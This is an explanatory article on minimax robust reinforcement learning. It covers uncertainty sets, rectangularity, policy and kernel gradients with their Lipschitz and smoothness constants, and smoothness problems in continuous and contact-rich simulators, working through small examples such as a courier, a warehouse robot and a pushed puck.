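# Minimax and adversarial robust reinforcement learning: algorithms, smoothness assumptions and guarantees

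## What does it mean to train a policy against a worst-case environment?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a trading program, learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. Standard methods assume that the environment where the agent will work behaves like the one where it learned, but often it doesn't. For example, an engineer may train a walking robot in a simulator whose friction is partly a guess, or a hospital may estimate the effect of a treatment from a small set of records. A policy that does very well in such a model can do poorly in the real world. Minimax robust reinforcement learning addresses this by replacing the single model with a set of models and looking for the policy that does best when an imagined opponent, the adversary, picks the model in the set that is worst for that policy.

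Robust reinforcement learning usually models the agent's interaction with its environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the environment is in some state s, such as a robot's position and speed. The agent takes an action a and incurs a cost c, and the environment moves at random to a next state s′. The transition kernel p gives the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Most of the theory concerns stationary policies, for which π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s, is the same at every time step.

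Later costs count for less than early ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the cost at step t by γᵗ, and the quantity of interest is the expected discounted cost

J(π, p) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³c₃ + … ],

where the average runs over the random starting state, the random actions and the random transitions. Much of the literature has the agent collect rewards instead, and calls their discounted sum the return. Cost is simply minus return. All formulas from here on use costs, so the policy minimises and the environment maximises. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, take every cost to lie between 0 and 1. This loses nothing, because adding a constant to all costs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged. With γ = 0.9 the total can then never exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

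### The minimax objective

An ordinary MDP has one kernel, and solving it means finding the policy with the lowest J. A robust MDP has a whole set of kernels 𝒫, the uncertainty set (some papers write "ambiguity set"), and the only thing anyone knows about the true kernel is that it lies somewhere in 𝒫. The problem becomes

min over π of max over p in 𝒫 of J(π, p).

It helps to take this in two stages. Hold a policy still and find the kernel that hurts it most. The cost that results is the policy's worst-case cost,

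Φ(π) = max over p in 𝒫 of J(π, p).

The goal is then to find the policy with the smallest Φ. Finding the worst kernel is the inner problem, and improving the policy is the outer problem. By definition, the adversary chooses the kernel after the policy is fixed, so Φ(π) is a guaranteed upper bound on the cost of π, whichever kernel in 𝒫 is the true one.

Planning for the worst case can change a decision, such as a courier's choice between two routes. The safe route always incurs a loss of 0.4. The fast route crosses an icy bridge, where the van slips with probability q. A slip incurs a loss of 1 and a clean crossing incurs none, so the expected loss is q. The courier's best estimate is q = 0.2, but it is based on few records, and q could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6. A courier who trusts this nominal value takes the bridge, because the expected loss of 0.2 is half that of the safe route. In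 the worst case, q = 0.6, the safe route is better.

Mixing the routes does not help. A courier who takes the bridge with probability x has expected cost

J(x, q) = 0.4(1 − x) + qx = 0.4 + (q − 0.4)x.

For any x above zero, the adversary's best response is q = 0.6, so Φ(x) = 0.4 + 0.2x, which is minimized at x = 0. The robust policy therefore always takes the safe route and guarantees a cost of 0.4. If the estimate was right, this is 0.2 more than necessary on every trip. The decision depends only on the upper end of the interval, not on how probable that value is thought to be. If q could be no higher than 0.35, the fast route would be better in the worst case as well.

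### What the adversary may choose

The simplest uncertainty set is a finite list of transition kernels. An analyst may have fitted several models to the same data, or have a simulator for each of several machines, and want a policy that performs well under all of them. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) study such lists in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, including some with only two kernels.

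More often the set surrounds an estimate. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes on the field, starts from a nominal kernel p̂, the average of the observed transitions, and admits every kernel that stays within ε of it, entry by entry:

|p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε for all s, a and s′.

The radius can be smaller for transitions with more observations. Other measures of distance also work, including the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an information-theoretic measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For example, suppose that a state and action have three possible next states, with nominal probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and future costs of 0, 1 and 5. The nominal expected cost is 0.7. If the set allows an L1 distance of 0.2, the adversary can move 0.1 of probability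 from the next state with no future cost to the one with the highest. This small change in the probabilities raises the expected cost to 1.2, an increase of about 70 per cent.

Grand-Clément states a statistical guarantee for uncertainty sets built from data. If the set contains the true kernel with probability 95 per cent, then with at least that probability the robust policy's real cost is no higher than its computed worst-case cost. This is because the worst-case cost is the maximum over all kernels in the set, including the true one whenever the set contains it.

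In robotics, a simulator computes transitions from physical parameters such as friction and mass, so nobody writes the kernel out as a table. The adversary picks a vector of parameter values from a plausible range, and 𝒫 contains one kernel for each vector. Such a set can be much tighter than a ball around an estimated kernel, because the ball also includes kernels that no friction or mass would produce. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes a related approach to problems with continuous states. Its adversary adjusts the parameters of a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves that gives the distribution of the next state. An adversary can also apply disturbance forces to the robot's body while it moves, an approach used mostly in training neural networks.

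### One choice or many

In the objective J(π, p), the adversary picks one transition kernel p before the first step and cannot change it, while the agent keeps reacting to what it observes. This fits a quantity like friction, which normally stays constant while a robot crosses a floor. Wind can change along the way, so it is closer to an adversary that chooses a new kernel at each step. The two problems can have very different solutions.

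The difference is easy to compute in a three-state example from Grand-Clément. From a home state, one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad state, but the agent does not know which action leads where. With his rewards converted to costs, the bad state has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. Both the good and bad states lead directly back to the home state. The uncertainty set contains two kernels, one for each way of matching the actions to the two states.

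Suppose first that the adversary fixes the arrangement permanently. The best stationary policy chooses between the two actions with equal probability at every visit home, so it ends up in the bad state half the time. For γ = 0.9, its worst-case cost is about 2.37. A policy with memory can choose at random once, use the resulting state to identify the good action, and take that action from then on, which lowers the worst-case cost to 0.45. So when the environment is fixed, the agent can find out which environment it is in, and the best policy may have to be history-dependent, meaning that its actions depend on what happened earlier as well as on the current state.

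If the adversary can instead rearrange the two actions at every visit, just before the agent moves, memory is useless because the agent learns nothing about this visit from the last one. The agent can then do no better than toss a coin, at a cost of 2.37. If the adversary also sees the agent's action before choosing the arrangement, it can make every trip end in the bad state, which raises the cost to 4.74. The available transition probabilities are the same in every case, but the best achievable cost rises tenfold because of changes in when the adversary chooses and what it knows.

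Anyone who uses robust reinforcement learning has to decide whether the uncertain conditions are constant but unknown or change during operation. An adversary that can change them at every step exaggerates the danger if they are constant, and one that must fix them in advance understates it if they change.

### Rectangular sets

Most of the theory restricts the shape of 𝒫 as well as its size. The restriction is rectangularity, and it means that the adversary's choices in different places are independent of one another. In the strongest version, the adversary picks a next-state distribution separately for every state-action pair. Such a set is sa-rectangular:

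𝒫 = the product over all pairs (s, a) of 𝒫(s, a),

where 𝒫(s, a) is a set of distributions over next states. An s-rectangular set is independent across states only:

𝒫 = the product over all states s of 𝒫(s),

where each member of 𝒫(s) specifies the transitions for all the actions in s together, so that a constraint may tie one action to another. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. Grand-Clément gives a handy test for the weaker property. Take two kernels from the set and build a third by copying the transitions out of some states from one of them and the rest from the other. If the result always belongs to the set, the set is s-rectangular.

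The home-state example passes this test because only the transitions out of home are uncertain. It is not sa-rectangular, because if one action leads to the bad state, the other must lead to the good one. If the set is enlarged until it is sa-rectangular, the adversary can make both actions lead to the bad state, and the cost is again 4.74, the same as against the adversary who sees the action. A result by Grand-Clément explains why the two costs match: against a stationary policy, an adversary who moves at each step after seeing the state and the action does exactly as much damage as one who chooses once from the smallest sa-rectangular set containing 𝒫. An adversary who sees the state but not the action corresponds in the same way to the smallest s-rectangular set. In both cases some stationary policy is optimal, so the agent gains nothing from memory. Assuming rectangularity therefore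 in effect gives the adversary some of the powers of a step-by-step opponent, even where the formula has it choose only once.

The two kinds of set also lead to different policies. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) note in *Robust Markov Decision Process* that an sa-rectangular problem always has an optimal policy that never randomises. An s-rectangular problem may not have one, as the coin toss at home shows, because the adversary can choose the bad arrangement for any predictable choice.

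Neither kind of set can express a quantity that several states share. Suppose a warehouse robot must round a corner and then push a crate, on a floor whose friction μ is unknown but lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The robot skids at the corner with probability 1 − μ, and the crate sticks with probability μ. If each mishap carries a penalty of 1 and there is no discounting, the expected penalty for the trip is (1 − μ) + μ = 1, whatever the friction. A rectangular set lets the friction differ between the corner and the crate, so the adversary chooses 0.2 at the corner and 0.8 at the crate, which raises the expected penalty to 1.6. Now suppose the robot could instead take a service lift for a fixed penalty of 1.3. A policy that is robust to the real uncertainty drives across the floor, but one that is robust to the rectangular set takes the lift and incurs an extra 0.3 to guard against a combination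 of frictions that cannot occur.

This is what researchers mean when they call rectangular sets conservative. Goyal and Grand-Clement press the complaint for problems in which a few common factors drive many transitions, and their remedy is a third kind of set, the r-rectangular set. It builds every transition from r shared factors:

p(s′ | s, a) = u₁(s, a)w₁(s′) + … + uᵣ(s, a)wᵣ(s′).

Each factor wᵢ is a distribution over next states, and the weights uᵢ(s, a) are known, non-negative and add up to 1. The adversary chooses each factor independently from that factor's own set, but the choice applies everywhere. For example, suppose each transition in a warehouse's aisles mixes a "dry floor" outcome with a "wet floor" outcome in known proportions. The adversary may make the wet outcome worse, but only in the same way in every aisle. Sa-rectangular sets are the special case in which every state-action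 pair has its own factor. Kitamura and colleagues note that the s-rectangular and r-rectangular families overlap, but neither contains the other.

The smallest example in Goyal and Grand-Clément has two states, one action and one factor, so both states share a single next-state distribution w. The uncertainty set contains only pairs (w, w), while the smallest s-rectangular set around it contains every pair (w₁, w₂). In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent starts in the first state and incurs a penalty of 1 whenever the state changes. With γ = 0.9 and a shared w, the most harmful distribution is close to fifty-fifty and gives a discounted total of about 5.0. If the adversary can choose a separate distribution for each state, it sends each state to the other, so the state changes at every step and the total reaches 10, the highest possible. An adversary restricted to a shared w but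 free to change it over time also reaches 10, by alternating.

Goyal and Grand-Clement also compared the two approaches numerically. In two test problems, the policy computed for an r-rectangular set had a lower cost than the policy computed for an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the nominal kernel. This is modest evidence for the r-rectangular model because its proponents chose the problems, but the result is in the direction the warehouse arithmetic suggests.

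The r-rectangular set doesn't suit every problem. It can't represent the warehouse floor, because its weights are non-negative. A factor that makes mishaps more likely in one place therefore can't make them less likely in another, whereas friction makes them less likely at the corner and more likely at the crate. Efficient computation with r-rectangular sets also relies on costs that depend only on the current state and action. Grand-Clément shows that when the cost also depends on the next state, finding the worst-case cost of a given policy is NP-hard even with a single factor, so no known algorithm handles every case in a reasonable time.

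Researchers accept rectangularity, even though it can make policies overly cautious, mostly because it makes computation easier. Evaluating a policy over general convex sets is also NP-hard, whereas rectangular sets allow the adversary's problem to be solved state by state. With general sets, there may also be no single policy that is optimal for every starting distribution. Grand-Clément gives an example where one unknown number governs the transitions out of two states and only the first step counts. If the agent certainly starts in the second state, the best policy always takes the first action there. If it starts in either state with equal probability, the best policy chooses by coin toss in the second state. This conflict cannot occur under sa-rectangularity, or under s-rectangularity with a convex set.

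### Where the problem came from

Worst-case training has roots in both robust control and operations research. Robust control is the design of controllers that must work for a whole family of machines, not just for one exact model. Goyal and Grand-Clement trace robust MDPs back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, the same year Soyster introduced robust optimisation for linear programs. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) later laid the foundations for robust convex problems in general, where the data lie somewhere in an uncertainty set and the constraints must hold for every value in it.

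The modern theory of robust MDPs dates from two papers published in 2005. Iyengar (2005) proposed a robust form of dynamic programming, the classical method of solving an MDP by computing each state's value from the values of its successors. Iyengar's version attaches a set of next-state distributions to each state-action pair, and the abstract uses the term "rectangularity" for the independence property. A few months later, El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) posed a robust control problem for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. They did so because the solution of a decision problem can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and in many applications the estimates of those probabilities are far from accurate. The s-rectangular version goes back to Epstein and Schneider in 2003, and Wiesemann and colleagues studied it at length ten years later.

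### Lipschitz and smooth functions

Dynamic programming uses rectangularity directly. Gradient methods, which improve a policy in many small steps toward lower cost, also need limits on how abruptly the cost can change from one step to the next. The two definitions below state these limits in the form Wang and colleagues used in 2023.

A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs,

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ L |x₁ − x₂|.

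The constant L is a speed limit: moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.01L. A function is ℓ-smooth if its gradient obeys the same kind of limit,

|f′(x₁) − f′(x₂)| ≤ ℓ |x₁ − x₂|.

With several variables, norms replace the absolute values. "Smooth" here means that the slope changes at a bounded rate, a narrower use than in other parts of mathematics, where the word often means that a function has derivatives of every order.

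Lipschitz continuity and smoothness are separate properties. The function |x| is 1-Lipschitz, but it is not ℓ-smooth for any ℓ, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The function x² is 2-smooth. It is not Lipschitz on the whole number line, because its slope grows without limit, but it is Lipschitz with L = 2 on the interval from −1 to 1. The bounded case is the relevant one for policies, because they consist of probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. However, a bounded interval does not guarantee either property. For example, √x is neither Lipschitz nor smooth on the interval from 0 to 1, because its slope grows without limit near zero.

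The constant ℓ limits the safe step size. Gradient descent on x² replaces x with x − η·2x, where η is the step size. Starting at x = 1, a step size of 1/2, which is 1/ℓ, reaches the minimum in one step. With η = 1 the method jumps between 1 and −1 forever, and with any larger η it moves further from the minimum each time. In general, a step size of 1/ℓ lowers an ℓ-smooth function unless the gradient is already zero. Without smoothness, no fixed step size guarantees this. On |x|, a step size of 0.1 moves from 0.05 to −0.05 and back again, and a smaller step size can produce the same oscillation over a shorter distance.

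Both definitions apply to the courier's cost, J(x, q) = 0.4 + (q − 0.4)x. It is 1-Lipschitz in the slip probability q, since x is at most 1, and 0.3-Lipschitz in the policy x, since q is never more than 0.3 away from 0.4. The slope in each variable is constant when the other is fixed. The worst case over a set can be less smooth. In the home-state example, an agent that takes the first action with probability x has a worst-case chance of max(x, 1 − x) of reaching the bad state on a single visit. That function is 1-Lipschitz, but it has a kink at x = 1/2, which is also the best policy.

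## How smoothly does the return depend on the policy and on the environment?

With finitely many states and actions, the expected discounted cost J(π, p) has gradients with respect to both the policy and the transition kernel, and the constants L and ℓ have explicit formulas. The return has the same constants. They are finite for every γ below 1, but they grow so fast as γ approaches 1 that the step sizes based on them become tiny. With continuous states, smoothness is an assumption, and many simulators violate it.

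### The two gradients

Three quantities appear in the formulas. The value v(s) is the expected discounted cost from state s onwards. The action value q(s, a) is the same cost when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The occupancy measure d(s) is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in s:

d(s) = (1 − γ) [ P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + … ].

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Dividing d(s) by this factor gives the expected number of visits to s, with later visits given less weight.

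The gradient in the policy is

∂J/∂π(a | s) = d(s) q(s, a) / (1 − γ).

This is the policy gradient theorem, and it has the same form as in an ordinary MDP because the kernel stays fixed. Wang and colleagues derive it by repeatedly differentiating the equation that links each state's value to the values of its successors. On every visit to s, raising the probability of a by a small amount adds that amount times q(s, a) to the cost, and d(s)/(1 − γ) is the expected discounted number of visits. The formula contains no derivative of d or q, although both depend on the policy, because the sum already includes the effect of the change on every later visit.

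The probabilities in a state must add up to 1, so only differences between actions matter. Moving a small probability δ from action b to action a changes the cost by about δ d(s) [q(s, a) − q(s, b)] / (1 − γ). In the home-state example, suppose the agent starts at home and chooses between the two actions with equal probability, and the first action leads to the bad state. The agent is home at every other step, which makes 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26 discounted visits when γ = 0.9. The action values are 2.82 and 1.92, and their difference of 0.9 is the discounted cost of one stay in the bad state. Moving δ towards the first action therefore adds 5.26 × 0.9 × δ = 4.74δ to the cost.

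The gradient in the kernel is

∂J/∂p(s′ | s, a) = d(s) π(a | s) [c(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)] / (1 − γ),

where the cost may also depend on the next state. The factor in square brackets is the cost of landing in s′, and the factors before it measure how often the agent is in s and takes a. The adversary does most damage by moving probability towards expensive next states from places that the policy visits often. Where the policy never takes an action, π(a | s) is zero and that action's transitions have no effect at all. At home, the agent takes the first action half the time, so moving δ of its probability from the bad state to the good one lowers the cost by 5.26 × 0.5 × 0.9 × δ = 2.37δ.

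If the kernel depends on a physical parameter ξ, the chain rule adds up the effects on all transitions. Wang and colleagues write the sum as an average,

∂J/∂ξ = E[ (∂ log p(s′ | s, a)/∂ξ) (c(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)) ] / (1 − γ),

with s drawn from d, a from the policy and s′ from the kernel, so samples from a simulator can estimate it. In the warehouse example, the effects of friction at the corner and at the crate have opposite signs, so they cancel in this sum and the gradient in the friction is zero.

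### Where the powers of 1 − γ come from

For costs between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues prove that J is L-Lipschitz in the policy with

L = √A / (1 − γ)²,

where A is the number of actions. The proof bounds the length of the gradient. No action value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), and the visit count brings in a second factor of 1/(1 − γ). The √A arises because each state has A entries in the gradient. The number of states does not appear, since the shares d(s) add up to 1 however many states there are.

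The smoothness constant in the policy has a third power:

ℓ = 2γA / (1 − γ)³.

Wang and colleagues take this smoothness constant from a 2021 analysis of ordinary MDPs by Agarwal and colleagues, and Kitamura and colleagues use the same value. Its power of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of sums over time. The slope of J measures the effect of one change in behaviour, which can happen at any step and affects all the costs after it. This gives two sums, each contributing a factor of 1/(1 − γ). Curvature measures the joint effect of two changes, so it adds a third sum, over the step at which the second change happens, and a third factor.

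The same count gives the rest of the constant. A policy change of length 1 changes the action probabilities in one state by at most √A in total, so two changes contribute a factor of A. If the later change affects where the agent goes next, the pair contributes at most 2γ²A/(1 − γ)³. If it affects only the agent's loss at that step, the pair contributes at most 2γA/(1 − γ)². These two bounds add up to 2γA/(1 − γ)³.

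These are upper bounds, and in many problems J is much flatter. In the home-state example with a fixed kernel, J is a straight line in the probability of the first action, so it has no curvature at all. But the powers of 1 − γ are not an artefact of the proofs, as a small example shows. An operator runs a machine that costs nothing while it works. At each step the operator acts carefully or, with probability x, hastily. A hasty action breaks the machine for good, and every later step costs 1. Solving for the value of the working state gives

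J(x) = γx / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γx)].

At x = 0 the slope is γ/(1 − γ)² and the curvature has magnitude 2γ²/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9 these are 90 and 1,620. A change in x also changes the probability of the careful action, so the slope and curvature measured along the policy vector are smaller, about 64 and 810. The general bounds for two actions are 141 and 3,600. This example shows that no proof can lower the power of 1/(1 − γ) in either bound.

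The example also shows how large curvature can slow gradient methods. At x = 1 the slope is only 0.9, a hundredth of its value at x = 0. An operator who is always hasty gains almost nothing from being slightly less hasty, because the machine still breaks soon. A gradient method with the safe step size 1/ℓ therefore needs about 3,000 steps to get from x = 1 to x = 0. With γ = 0.99, it needs about 2.7 million steps.

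### How smooth is the cost in the kernel?

Wang and colleagues also prove that J is Lipschitz in the kernel, with constant √(SA)/(1 − γ)², where S is the number of states. The two powers of 1 − γ have the same origin as before. The machine example confirms them if the operator has only one action and x is the probability that this action breaks the machine, because J(x) is then unchanged but x belongs to the environment. The bound is somewhat loose because the proof replaces every π(a | s) by 1. These probabilities add up to 1 in each state, so keeping them would remove the √A.

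Wang and colleagues give a smoothness constant of 2γS²/(1 − γ)³ for the kernel, while *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2024) gives 2γS/(1 − γ)³. The later paper credits its value to Wang and colleagues and does not prove it, so the difference could be a copying error, but the smaller value is correct. A kernel change of length 1 can shift at most √S of probability in total among the next states of one state-action pair, and averaging over actions cannot increase that. Two such changes contribute a factor of S, just as two policy changes contribute A, and the rest of the calculation is the same. The bound with S² is also valid, but a step size based on it is S times smaller than necessary.

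The table gives the constants for a problem with four actions and 100 states.

| Constant | Formula | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, policy | √A/(1 − γ)² | 200 | 20,000 |
| Smoothness, policy | 2γA/(1 − γ)³ | 7,200 | 7.92 million |
| Lipschitz, kernel | √(SA)/(1 − γ)² | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Smoothness, kernel (Lin and colleagues) | 2γS/(1 − γ)³ | 180,000 | 198 million |
| Smoothness, kernel (Wang and colleagues) | 2γS²/(1 − γ)³ | 18 million | 19.8 billion |

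At γ = 0.9 the safe step for the policy is 1/7,200, or about 0.00014. At γ = 0.99, where costs a hundred steps ahead still matter, it is about 0.00000013. The Lipschitz constants are just as conservative. The total cost at γ = 0.9 lies between 0 and 10, so a constant of 200 allows a policy change of length 0.05 to move the cost across its entire range. The constants matter mainly because proofs of convergence need some finite value. People who run these methods on real problems would normally try much larger steps and check whether the cost falls.

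Wang and colleagues derived a global convergence theorem from these lemmas, which Kitamura and colleagues refute. The refutation does not affect the gradients or the constants. The worst-case cost Φ has the same Lipschitz constant in the policy as J, but does not inherit J's smoothness.

### When the policy and the kernel move together

All the constants so far hold one variable fixed while the other moves. That suits a double-loop method, which searches for a bad kernel with the policy held still and then takes a policy step with the kernel held still. A single-loop method takes one small step in each and repeats, so every step relies on a gradient that the opponent's last move has already changed. Its analysis needs a limit on that change too. Lin and colleagues state it as

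|∇J(π, p) − ∇J(π′, p′)| ≤ ℓ′ ( |π − π′| + |p − p′| ),

once for the gradient in the policy and once for the gradient in the kernel, with a separate constant for each.

A function can be smooth in each variable separately without being jointly smooth. The courier's cost, J(x, q) = 0.4 + (q − 0.4)x, has a smoothness constant of zero in each variable, but its slope in x is q − 0.4, which changes as fast as q does. The slope is −0.1 at q = 0.3, where the courier should take the bridge more often, and 0.1 at q = 0.5, where the courier should take it less. The joint constant here is only 1, but in general it can be infinite. For example, the function f(x, y) = xy ln(x² + y²), with f = 0 at the origin, has a curvature below 3 in x alone and in y alone. At x = 0, its slope in x is 2y ln|y|. As y moves from 0 to 0.001, that slope changes by about 14 times the distance moved. For a move from 0 to one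 millionth, the ratio is about 28, and it grows without limit as the move shrinks.

Lin and colleagues show that J cannot behave like this in a finite problem. They differentiate J once in the policy and once in the kernel and bound the result, which proves that finite constants exist, but they do not give their values. The count of paired changes supplies one. With one change in the policy and one in the kernel, the mixed curvature is at most

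2γ√(SA)/(1 − γ)³ + √S/(1 − γ)².

For four actions, 100 states and γ = 0.9, this is 37,000, between the separate constants for the policy and the kernel. So smoothness, at least, adds no new order of difficulty for a single-loop method in a finite problem.

### What continuous states require

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so S is infinite and the bounds for the kernel are useless. The theory instead needs an assumption about how much the costs and the dynamics change between nearby states. If slightly less friction moves the robot's next position by a millimetre, the effect on J is small only if the value v is nearly the same a millimetre away.

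One version of the assumption measures changes in the dynamics by the L1 distance between next-state distributions. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes that moving the state by a distance δ changes the reward by at most L_r δ and the next-state distribution by at most L_P δ. With rewards between −1 and 1, the paper proves that the action value of every policy is Lipschitz in the state, with constant L_r + γL_P/(1 − γ). The second term arises because a shift in the distribution can change the expected future value by at most the size of the shift times the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). If the policy's action probabilities also change by at most L_π δ, then v is Lipschitz too, with an extra L_π/(1 − γ) in the constant.

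This works for any γ below 1, but the L1 condition is strict. If the dynamics are deterministic, two nearby states usually have different successors. The next-state distributions then do not overlap, so their L1 distance is 2, the maximum, however close the successors are, and no finite L_P exists. Bukharin and colleagues name the Pendulum task and the MuJoCo physics simulator as examples of smooth environments. Motion in both is smooth in the everyday sense, at least away from contacts, but without added noise it fails the L1 condition.

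Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest average distance over which probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other, so for two certain outcomes it is simply the distance between them. A Lipschitz MDP satisfies three conditions. When the state and the action together move by a distance δ,

- the cost changes by at most L_c δ, and
- the next-state distribution moves by at most L_P δ in Wasserstein distance.

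A policy is Lipschitz with constant L_π if moving the state by δ moves the policy's distribution over actions by at most L_π δ in Wasserstein distance. Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta studied policy gradients in Lipschitz Markov decision processes in 2015.

To see what follows, start two copies of the system a distance δ apart. Their actions differ by at most L_π δ, so states and actions together differ by at most (1 + L_π)δ, and the next states by at most L_P(1 + L_π)δ. The gap can grow by this factor at every step, while discounting shrinks its importance by γ. If

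γL_P(1 + L_π) < 1,

the differences in cost form a convergent series, and q is Lipschitz with constant L_c / [1 − γL_P(1 + L_π)]. Otherwise the series may diverge and the argument gives nothing.

The condition is easy to violate. For example, if an object moves by exactly the amount the agent pushes it, then s′ = s + a and L_P = 1. With γ = 0.95 and a policy that reacts only mildly to the position, L_π = 0.1, the product is 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, which exceeds 1. The condition would hold only if L_π were below about 0.053, or below about 0.010 with γ = 0.99.

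The value can be Lipschitz even when the condition fails. If the policy pushes the object back towards zero, with a = −0.1s, then s′ = 0.9s and two copies of the system approach each other. With cost |s|, the value is |s|/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 6.9|s|, which is Lipschitz. The condition still fails because it assumes that the policy's reaction always drives the copies apart, whereas a good controller brings them together.

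Suppose the policy instead pushes the object away from zero, with a = 0.1s, and the cost is |s|, capped at 1. The value function is then not Lipschitz, even though the cost and the dynamics both are. Starting from s = 0.01, the discounted cost is about 3.3, which gives an average slope of 330 between zero and the starting point. Starting from s = 0.0001, it is about 0.29, which gives an average slope of 2,900. Near zero the value grows roughly like the square root of s, so its slope is unbounded.

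When v is Lipschitz in the state with constant L_v, J is also Lipschitz in the environment. If the adversary can move every next-state distribution by at most ε in Wasserstein distance, the cost changes by at most γL_v ε/(1 − γ). For the stabilising policy with ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.95 × 6.9 × 0.01/0.05 = 1.31. A steady push of 0.01 away from zero raises the cost by exactly that amount, so the bound can be tight.

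Random disturbances in the dynamics can limit the slope of v even when a system fails the Wasserstein condition. If the next state includes Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, two next-state distributions whose centres are δ apart overlap enough that their L1 distance is at most 0.8δ/σ. The result of Bukharin and colleagues then applies. For the unstable object with σ = 0.1, the slope of v is at most about 168, whereas it had no limit in the noiseless system.

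Bukharin and colleagues also ask whether requiring a smooth policy sacrifices much performance. They prove that a smooth environment has a policy within 2ε/(1 − γ) of the optimum whose action probabilities change at a rate of at most A ln(A) L_Q/ε, where A is the number of actions and L_Q is the Lipschitz constant of the action value. This policy chooses actions at random, giving higher probability to actions with higher values. A smaller ε brings the policy closer to the optimum but raises the limit on its rate of change. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the policy may be 2 short of the optimum, and the limit is still about 55 L_Q. A smoother policy may do as well in a particular problem, but the theorem is no reason to expect values of L_π near 0.05.

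A smooth policy also limits the effect of sensor errors, even if the environment is not smooth. Bukharin and colleagues show that if these errors displace the observed state by at most ε, the value changes by at most 2L_π ε/(1 − γ)². The factor 1 − γ is squared, as in finite problems, because the error can act at any step and affects all the rewards that follow.

### Contacts, thresholds and chaos

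Physical simulators break these assumptions in several ways, one of which is a cost that jumps. Bukharin and colleagues mention Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that collects smoothly varying rewards in flight and a lump sum when it lands or crashes. They argue that a smooth policy should still suit most states, because the jump affects only a vanishing fraction of them. This is less reassuring for worst-case training, because every flight ends in one of the affected states. With deterministic dynamics, the value also jumps at any state in the air where a tiny change decides between landing and crashing. An adversary that looks for the worst engine power or wind will tend to find these cases.

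Contact makes the motion itself discontinuous. A foot that swings 5.1 centimetres above the ground clears a 5-centimetre kerb, but one that swings at 4.9 centimetres trips. Even with a clean bounce, a ball's state at a fixed time is a discontinuous function of its starting position. Suppose a ball flies at 1 metre per second towards a wall 1 metre away. After one second, a ball that started a millimetre closer has bounced and is flying back, while one that started a millimetre further away is still flying forwards, so their positions are almost the same but their velocities are opposite.

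Chaotic motion has no jumps at all and can still be worse. Let s be a position on a circle of circumference 1, and let each step double it, s′ = 2s, with whole turns dropped. After 20 steps, an initial difference of one millionth has grown to the size of the circle. If the cost is the smooth function ½(1 + cos 2πs), the discounted cost from s is

v(s) = ½ [ (1 + cos 2πs) + γ(1 + cos 4πs) + γ²(1 + cos 8πs) + … ].

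For γ ≥ 1/2, this function is, up to a constant, a Weierstrass function, which is continuous everywhere but differentiable nowhere. At γ = 0.95, a gradient method therefore has no gradient to follow from any starting point, even though the costs and dynamics are smooth.

Averaging over random variation often restores smoothness. In the doubling example, averaging over a starting position with a standard deviation of 0.01 nearly eliminates the terms of the series after the sixth, and the average cost is smooth. Randomising the policy's actions has a similar effect. If the outcome of a single decision lies between 0 and 1 and the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its action, the expected outcome is Lipschitz in the mean action with constant 0.4/σ and smooth with constant 0.48/σ², however abruptly the outcome itself changes with the action. These constants grow as the noise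 shrinks, from 4 and 48 at σ = 0.1 to 40 and 4,800 at σ = 0.01.

The benefit can extend to the environment's parameters. Suppose that a robot pushes a puck at 2 metres per second towards a table edge 1 metre away. The puck stops after 0.204/μ metres, where μ is the friction coefficient, so it falls off whenever μ is below 0.204. The penalty for falling is therefore a step function of μ. Its slope is zero on both sides of the step, so an adversary cannot use the slope to find the values of μ that cause a fall. If the robot's speed varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, the probability of a fall declines gradually, from 76 per cent at μ = 0.19 to 50 per cent at 0.204 and 22 per cent at 0.22, with a slope of about −20 near 0.204.

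Differentiating each simulated run with its noise held fixed still gives a slope of zero, because in each run the puck either falls or stays on the table. The policy gradient theorem gives the correct slope for the robot's policy, because it uses the change in the probability of each speed and never differentiates the fall. For the friction, an adversary can estimate the slope by comparing the share of falls at two nearby values, but this takes many runs.

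Some jumps in the cost remain even when the actions are noisy. If a robot's motors shut off whenever the battery voltage is below a fixed limit, the cost jumps at that limit whatever the robot does. The adversary has a gradient to follow only if the voltage itself varies at random.

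## Why is the worst-case return not smooth, and what takes the gradient's place?

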